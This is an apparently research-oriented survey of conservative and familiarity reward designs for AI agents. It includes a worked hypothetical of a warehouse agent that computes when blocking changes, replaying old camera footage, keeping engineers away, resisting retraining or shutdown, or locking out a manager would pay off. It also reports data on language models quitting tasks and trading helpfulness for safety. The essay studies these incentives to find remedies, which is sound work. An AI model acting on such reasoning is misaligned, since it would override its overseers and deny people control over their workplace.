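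This proposal makes doing nothing the acceptable default when every plan looks bad. That protects against interference, because the system would need support from every piece of the plan to block a crew, but none to let them work. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't exempt inaction, and judges it by its worst case like any other policy. The veto depends on the system having learned that obstructing people is bad.

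An agent that is cautious about outcomes can do serious harm even when there is no one for it to obstruct. *ai learn to be conservative then learn to be less so* mentions an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients so that their pain after an operation stays at the usual level. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the agent first learn what typically happens in many small simulated worlds, where people eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on dangerous conveyor belts. Researchers would then try to make the agent less conservative while still avoiding bad side effects. This is a research plan and reports no results. The second stage is harder, because someone has to tell the agent that patients would be glad to be free of the usual pain.

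### When the trusted policy is an imitation

For language models, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that penalising an advanced agent for moving away from such a policy could fail, because the policy only imitates the people it learned from.

One problem is that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator, the usual measure, doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people it imitates. Suppose people never do X, and the imitator matches them except that, under uncertainty, it gives X a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only −log 0.99, about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly does X 1% of the time and receives no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

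New situations make this worse. After something unprecedented, the imitator's data contain no record of what people do, so a careful imitator assigns some probability to many kinds of behaviour. It assigns more to behaviours that are simple to describe, and "from now on, do whatever earns the most reward" is quite simple. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such a switch. An agent that makes the switch with certainty incurs a one-time penalty of log 1,000, about 6.9. The history then fits the switch, so the imitator predicts more of the same, and later steps add almost no penalty however long the agent runs.

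Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a total divergence from the base policy that depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the reward and the event. The divergence doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and at least one almost always remains. Replacing the divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. An agent limited in that way makes an action more likely only if the action maximises the flawed reward, even when the base policy copies the people perfectly.

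To test whether real systems show similar behavior, the researchers had the language model Mixtral play a student and trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. Mixtral also served as the base policy, and the agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The first few silences used most of the budget, and after them Mixtral itself was likely to produce more silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching above this agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

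A budget of 10 allows an agent to settle on behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. The tighter budget helped somewhat. The agent with a budget of 10 only partly managed to stay silent, and the judge preferred it to the other agent in 82.3% of comparisons. Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation didn't make the silences rarer.

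The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agent exploited the base model's readiness to continue a simple behaviour, silence. But silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies are generally simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. The risk it describes also applies to occupancy penalties whenever the reference policy is learned by imitating people.

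The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.6 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of asking for help. As long as the true model of the people is among those kept, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the people. An action the people would never take then gets a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows it.

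This fixes the argument in theory, but nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on a handful of separately trained models without good reason to think they cover all the important possibilities. They also accept that any such limit may hold back an agent that could do much better than people.

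### Asking where mistakes are irreversible

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and see what works. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop that assumption and score an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole life, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

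Their first result is that, in general, an agent either constantly asks its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes, both the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking can approach zero as the time horizon grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where an action can make better states permanently unreachable. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar past state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If the distance to that state is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.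 Otherwise, it usually takes the proposed action. The method assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as good in a similar one, with a possible loss proportional to the distance between them.

In this design, familiarity determines only who makes the decision. The agent never observes its reward, and it doesn't plan ahead to avoid asking. If the shelves move, it asks the foreman, and it gains nothing by moving them back. Of the designs in this section, this one best avoids the side incentives. A designer could reintroduce them by penalizing the agent for each question and training it over a long horizon, because the agent would then incur far fewer penalties if the warehouse stayed the same.

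The agent may have to ask its mentor a great many questions. In a world that takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 530,000 when n is 10, and 930,000 when n is 100. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

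The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which is hard to get right. In the video games CoinRun and Maze, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did worse than a simple rule of asking for help when the agent had spent a long time on a level without solving it. A robot with a poor detector could mistake reflections on the water in the flooded aisle for a polished floor and drive in without asking for help.

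### When nobody is there to ask

Without a mentor, Cohen and Hutter's agent has no basis for choosing among policies when they all have a worst case of zero. The theorem's protection does not cover those steps either, because it depends on the mentor acting then.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent choose at each step between committing to a policy it already has and abstaining for a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that caution isn't always sufficient. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent can't safely find out whether committing would earn more than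 abstaining, and the best it can do is abstain forever.

The algorithm takes a course between these extremes. It commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that committing is harmful. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero over time. The agent can't influence which inputs arrive, so interference is impossible in this model. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is false for the car on the winding road and doubtful for a robot that stops in front of a fire exit.

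Tests of language models give a rough measure of how much abstaining reduces helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions left out important details, and the simulator was designed to create risky situations. One version of the prompt told the model that it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares scores under the ordinary prompt and the prompt with the quitting instruction.

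| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, including several open models that hardly ever quit, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Telling the models only that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to the models' strong tendency to finish whatever they start.

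Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three quarters of its tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Helpfulness was also already only about 1 out of 3, so it could not fall much. In routine work with clear instructions, where a model would usually have succeeded, each unnecessary stop would reduce helpfulness more.

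## A capable agent that could stop its surroundings from changing

When a language model quits a task, someone else has to deal with the bank account or the smart lock. An agent has less reason to withdraw if it runs a whole building, earns reward for familiar conditions and can stop people from changing them. Nobody has built and tested such an agent. The case below is hypothetical and its numbers don't come from a study, but we can use it to calculate how much the agent would give up to keep things as they are.

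### What prevention and restoration are worth

Suppose the agent runs the warehouse, including its doors, robots and delivery schedule. Conditions are either familiar or unfamiliar. At each step, familiar conditions become unfamiliar with probability q, perhaps because a manager reorganises the shelves, and they never change back. The agent's reward includes α log p(s) with a fixed reference p, and log p(s) is lower by Δ in unfamiliar conditions, so the agent loses αΔ of reward at each unfamiliar step. The agent can block the change for as long as it likes, but it loses c of reward per step of blocking because it gets less work done.

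Write L for the expected loss from letting the change come. Once it has come, the agent loses αΔ on every step, or αΔ/(1 − γ) in total. The change arrives at the next step with probability q. Otherwise the agent is back where it started, so

L = γ [ q αΔ/(1 − γ) + (1 − q) L ]

which gives

L = αΔ γq / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − q)) ]

Blocking forever costs c/(1 − γ), and this is less than L when

c < αΔ γq / (1 − γ(1 − q))

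Let α be 0.1 and q be 0.01, and let the new conditions be a thousand times less probable than the old ones, so that Δ is ln 1000, or about 6.9. Each step in the new conditions then reduces the reward by about 0.69. With γ at 0, the threshold for c is 0 and the agent never blocks the change. The threshold rises to about 0.057 with γ at 0.9 and about 0.344 with γ at 0.99. With γ at 0.99, the agent would give up a third of a point on every step, forever, to prevent a change that would otherwise arrive after a hundred steps on average.

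The rarity of a change protects people less than one might expect, because the threshold depends on how the average wait for the change, 1/q, compares with the agent's planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ). When the two are equal, the threshold is about half of αΔ. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches the full 0.69 for any q above zero.

The model leaves out any benefit of the change. If the new shelves increased task reward by more than 0.69 per step, the agent would prefer to have them. But people also change things for reasons that no task reward covers, such as giving the neighbours quieter nights.

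Once the change has happened, an agent that permanently restores the old conditions gets αΔ more reward on every later step. Restoring them is therefore worth a one-time loss of reward of up to αΔγ/(1 − γ), or about 68 when γ is 0.99. If the conditions could drift again at the same rate, that limit would be about 34.

When undoing a change carries the same penalty as preventing it, the agent does better to wait. If the penalty is 10 for either, preventing the change now loses the agent 10, but undoing it later loses only about 5.3 on average, because γ discounts later penalties. Such an agent would look perfectly tolerant of change until the first real reorganisation, so a safety test without one would not reveal the problem.

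### What greater capability changes

The same formula applies to a more capable agent, but the agent can prevent change while losing less work. A robot that has to block an aisle with pallets loses a lot of work. An agent that controls the delivery schedule can keep postponing the van that brings the new shelves and lose almost nothing. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, makes the general point that more capable agents have more options for satisfying a penalty in ways its designers didn't foresee.

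An agent's foresight also depends on how well it learns. The designer sets γ, but a weak learner may never discover a payoff hundreds of steps away, so it behaves as if γ were lower. The HauntedHouse agent, which accepted surprise early in exchange for calm later, needed an exploration bonus to find the safe room. Designers could try to keep an agent short-sighted by limiting how well it predicts the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues reject this approach for agents with impact penalties, because those agents need such predictions to avoid side effects.

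The best experimental evidence concerns perception. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave agents a learned model that keeps track of objects out of view. One of their test worlds has an empty room and a room where particles move until the agent stops them. The agent sees only a small area around itself. An agent trained with SMiRL on what it could see often hid in the empty room and left the particles alone. An agent that used the model's beliefs instead of the raw view, and was rewarded for keeping those beliefs close to their average so far, looked for the particles and stopped them. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them.

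The pattern was similar in a Doom arena and a 3D room with a bouncing box, with three training runs per method. So an agent that knows about things it can't see may not be able to avoid change by staying where it sees none, and will go and deal with those things instead.

Rhinehart and colleagues also distinguish rewarding an agent for certainty from rewarding it for keeping things the same. In theory, an agent rewarded only for certainty doesn't resist predictable changes. It could accept the new shelves after reading the manager's plan for them. In the Doom arena, though, their certainty agent still shot monsters, which, like people, are hard to predict.

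The paper ends by warning that several robots with this kind of reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent among living things might trap or destroy them unless cooperating left it with less uncertainty. This is the nearest published version of the argument in this section, although its reference is the agent's own recent history. Arbital describes "stasis incentives" under impact penalties, which could lead an agent to set up a weather-control system so that its later actions can't disturb the weather. The Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* uses "clinginess" for an agent's tendency to take precautions against other people's effects because its penalty counts them too. No published version for a reference fixed by training data has turned up, though one may well exist in a forum thread.

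A capable agent can also imagine stranger events. Arbital describes a proposed impact penalty written as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. A familiarity reward can have the same problem if p is a bell curve, because −log p then grows with the square of the distance from the average. A reading 1,000 standard deviations from the average gives a penalty of about 500,000 before weighting. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that reading adds 50 to the expected penalty, seven times the Δ of the new shelves. An agent would start guarding against such events once it became able to consider them.

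### Making the sensors report familiar readings

If p scores camera images, the agent can replay footage from March instead of moving any shelves. A permanent replay that started after the reorganisation would earn the same 68 as restoring the real layout, so the agent would choose whichever was easier. For software with access to the camera system, that is probably the replay. The replay could also earn more than the real warehouse did, because the agent can show itself the most probable image all day.

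Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse this kind of shortcut using an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. One of their idealised agents gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. They argue that once this agent is confident the box exists, it will program the box to output a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge won't use the box consistently, because it would learn nothing from it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. A fixed familiarity reward differs a little from a reward for prediction, because a predictable but unfamiliar sequence would score badly, so the agent would have to feed itself familiar sequences.

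An agent that replaces its own inputs blinds itself, as Ring and Orseau point out. While watching old footage, the warehouse agent would still be driving robots around people it could no longer see. It would also lose 0.69 on every step after an engineer repaired the camera feed, so it would have a reason to keep engineers away. Ring and Orseau find that when the environment can alter an agent's code, their prediction-seeking agent comes to resemble one whose only aim is to survive. But to watch for threats, it has to let in observations that it may fail to predict.

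*Model-based Utility Functions* tries to avoid this problem by calculating the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows the footage is old then gains nothing from replaying it. But if an agent with a familiarity reward can no longer improve its score by faking the picture, its best remaining option is to move the real shelves or stop the real work crew. Rhinehart and colleagues' agents changed in much the same way when their reward was based on the model's beliefs instead of the raw view.

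*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the information a reward function receives from tampering with the reward function itself. For the warehouse agent, the second kind would mean editing p so that everything counts as familiar. The agent would then be indifferent to harmless changes such as new shelves, but also to dangerous ones such as fires.

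### New staff, new instructions, retraining and shutdown

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They study such goals by drawing arrows from causes to effects. If no path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through an event to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause that event. A path doesn't prove that it has one, because a reward function's output doesn't always depend on every input. Whether a new foreman counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on the details of p.

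A density model p trained on camera images from a warehouse with one foreman may give a new foreman a low probability. A new foreman would be familiar if the images covered years of staff turnover, or if p recorded only that a person in a yellow jacket is present. Where a new foreman would get a low probability, an agent that writes the rota and handles staff training could make the old one hard to replace.

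New instructions count as unfamiliar if p covers the text of requests, or if carrying them out leads to places outside the log. Arbital warns that an AI that plans across tasks may influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks. The warehouse agent could similarly do familiar jobs promptly and raise problems with new ones until people stopped asking for anything new.

Retraining can affect the reward briefly, because the engineers, downtime and test runs may look strange, and for much longer through what the retrained agent does afterwards. Suppose blocking lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, so the present agent expects to lose 10 in total by blocking forever. If its successor would let the manager reorganise, the expected loss is about 34. Judged by the present reward, retraining therefore adds a loss of about 24, and the agent would accept a further loss of up to that much to avoid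 it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the general version, in which agents in a toy universe have an incentive to avoid creating successors with materially different rewards and to block processes that would corrupt their own.

This assumes that the agent judges the future by its present reference. If it instead cares about the reward it will actually receive, and the engineers plan to refit p to the new layout, it benefits from the retraining. Such an agent would have a reason to influence what goes into the new reference, which Everitt and colleagues would call feedback tampering.

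Whether an agent prefers to be shut down can depend more on whether scoring continues after shutdown than on how familiar shutdown is. Suppose a familiar step has probability 0.1, so it scores 0.1 × log 0.1, about −0.23. If scoring stops at shutdown, an agent with no other reward loses 23 by running forever and nothing by switching off, so it prefers to be switched off. Adding a task reward of 1 per step raises the value of running to +77, so the agent prefers to stay on. If scoring continues after shutdown, a dark, idle warehouse is familiar when the log includes nights, but an emergency stop mid-shift may not be.

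*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* proves that, under some assumptions, an agent facing shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid it. For any goal under which shutdown is best, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces another goal that fits the training data equally well. A patient agent with the second goal avoids shutdown because it can collect the reward repeatedly. The swap has this effect for more states when the discount factor γ is higher. The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that the training data don't determine the value of unfamiliar states. A familiarity reward breaks both conditions, since log p is often negative and gives every unfamiliar state a definite low value. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply, although a trained agent might still learn a goal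 other than the reward it was given.

### Whether taking control is too unfamiliar to pay

In the warehouse, the penalty for unfamiliar conditions can be too small to deter the agent from locking out the manager or seizing the camera system. The main counterargument is that either action would itself be very unfamiliar, so the reward should deter it. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar reluctance to make unprecedented things happen.

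Suppose taking control requires ten steps with a gap of 2Δ, which makes them a million times less probable than normal conditions. After that, the old conditions persist for good. With γ at 0.99, the ten steps cost

2αΔ (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) ≈ 13.2

If the agent lets the change happen, it loses L, about 34.4, in reward. It loses less by taking control, even though doing so is twice as unfamiliar as the change it prevents, because taking control lasts only ten steps, while the new shelves would be permanent.

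Permanent stability is a strong assumption. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible for institutions and goals to last for a very long time, but a warehouse agent would probably have less control. The agent doesn't need complete control, though. If taking control only cut the chance of change per step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the total cost would be about 18.8, well below 34.4.

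The result reverses when the gap during the takeover exceeds about 5.2Δ, and the agent then leaves the manager alone. This break-even point depends heavily on the agent's patience. With γ at 0.9 it is only 0.13Δ, so the reply succeeds easily. With γ at 0.999 it is about 91Δ, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is much better protected because it considers a model in which an unprecedented event ends all reward. Later stability can't make up for a permanent loss, whereas the penalty under a familiarity reward stops as soon as the strange steps are over. A designer could try to imitate this with extremely large penalties, but that would bring back the agent that guards against readings 1,000 standard deviations out. The usual fix is to put a lower limit on log p, which also limits the total penalty for a takeover. If no gap can count as more than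 5Δ and γ is 0.99, this ten-step takeover always gains the agent more discounted reward than it loses.

A hard constraint on log p at every step avoids the trade-off if its floor is set correctly. If the floor is between Δ and 2Δ below normal, the agent may accept the new shelves but may not take control. If the floor is less than Δ below normal, the agent must stop the new shelves when it can do so by familiar means. The designer must choose the floor without knowing how strange future reforms will look. Krakovna and colleagues object more generally that constraints are too inflexible. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't break eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward. A weaker guarantee that limits how often violations occur, like the one in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, wouldn't be enough by itself here, because ten strange steps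 in a million barely affect the rate.

An agent could also take control through a series of ordinary steps. Postponing any one delivery is routine, and if p scores only the present scene, a year of postponements may never get an unusual score.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of active inference, arguing that its objective promotes cautious behaviour. Active inference agents also look for observations that reduce ambiguity, which improves their estimates of risk. In the warehouse, this would help an agent find out that the new shelves are safe, but a preference fixed to the old layout would still penalise it by 0.69 per step. The same paper equates an agent's well-being with the log-probability that its world model assigns to its observations. An AI that protected people's well-being in this sense would have some reason to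 carry out the plans they expect, but also to prevent pleasant surprises.

### Five remedies

For each of five changes to the design, the table gives the agent's expected loss of reward if it lets its surroundings change and if it takes control. γ is 0.99 except in the second row.

| Design | Letting the change come | Taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 34.4 | 13.2 |
| Horizon of one step (γ = 0) | 0 | 1.4 |
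| Reference that includes human-made change | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Updating reference | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| Familiarity of the agent's own state only | 0 | 0 |
| Charge only for losses the agent causes | 0 | 12.9 |

All five remove the incentive to take control, though some do so by a narrow margin.

**A short horizon** already exists in some language-model systems. The novelty penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* covers up to 512 candidate answers and no later state. A short horizon rules out any recovery that has to get worse before it gets better, such as a robot's way out of a strange corner. Where the reward scores the next state, as in some of the robot methods, an agent can still gain up to 0.69 by undoing a change in a single action. Selection between agents can also reveal an incentive that each agent's own horizon hides, as happened with the news recommenders.

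**A reference that includes human-made change** makes the gap smaller. The figures assume that the log contains enough past reorganisations to make a new layout ten times less probable than the old one, instead of a thousand times. The margin is still small. With γ at 0.995, the penalty is about 31 for letting the change happen and about 13.5 for taking control, so the agent again has an incentive to take control. The log also can't include future layouts, so the designer has to rely on a density model that treats new layouts as variations on old ones, and such a model may also miss a dangerous arrangement.

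**An updating reference** works better with patient agents. The figures assume that the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth at each step. Even with γ very close to 1, letting the change happen lowers the agent's total discounted reward by at most about 6.9, while taking control lowers it by about 9. But the agent gets used to bad conditions as readily as good ones, so if a leak grows slowly, it comes to treat a wet floor as normal. The agent can also gain by choosing what enters its record, as the agents of Berseth and colleagues could. A slower update reduces both problems but restores some of the incentive to interfere.

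**Measuring only the agent's own state** removes the surroundings from the reward, so new shelves and new staff no longer lower it. Locking out the manager doesn't lower it either, as long as the robots move normally while they do it. The reward therefore no longer deters strange behaviour towards people, which was much of its appeal as a safety measure. Changes to the surroundings can still affect the reward if they change the robots' own state, as when a new floor makes them slip.

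**Charging only for change the agent causes** requires a baseline, and the form of the comparison matters. Suppose the designer subtracts the log-probability of what would have happened without the agent. The agent can't affect that quantity, so subtracting it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves all the incentives as they were. The designer has to charge for losses relative to the baseline and give no credit for gains:

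α max( log p(baseline) − log p(actual), 0 )

If the manager reorganises in both worlds, the agent is not penalised, and it gains nothing by preventing the reorganisation. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues have a similar effect, because they score the agent as though the delicate part of the world had developed by default.

With this baseline, the agent no longer has a reason to get out of trouble it didn't cause. If a pipe bursts and the idle robot in the baseline is also standing in water, the real robot gains no familiarity by driving out. Somebody must also decide what happens by default, and Krakovna and colleagues leave that choice to future work. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* points out that if people see an agent do nothing, they may well conclude that the design has failed and build another, so the true baseline could contain a different AI. Arbital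 describes a related problem in which two AIs are each ready to take over the other's task. Each can therefore calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, even though together they have a very large effect.

People's reactions cause the hardest problem. If the penalty doesn't count what people do in response to the agent's actions, the agent can avoid it by getting them to do its work, for example by persuading the foreman to cancel the new shelves. If the penalty does count their reactions, the agent may have a reason to restrict what they can do. One commenter on the clinginess post doubts the second problem, because holding people in place would itself be a large effect that the penalty should count. The post's author suspects that no concise rule can separate manipulation from ordinary influence without a difficult judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.
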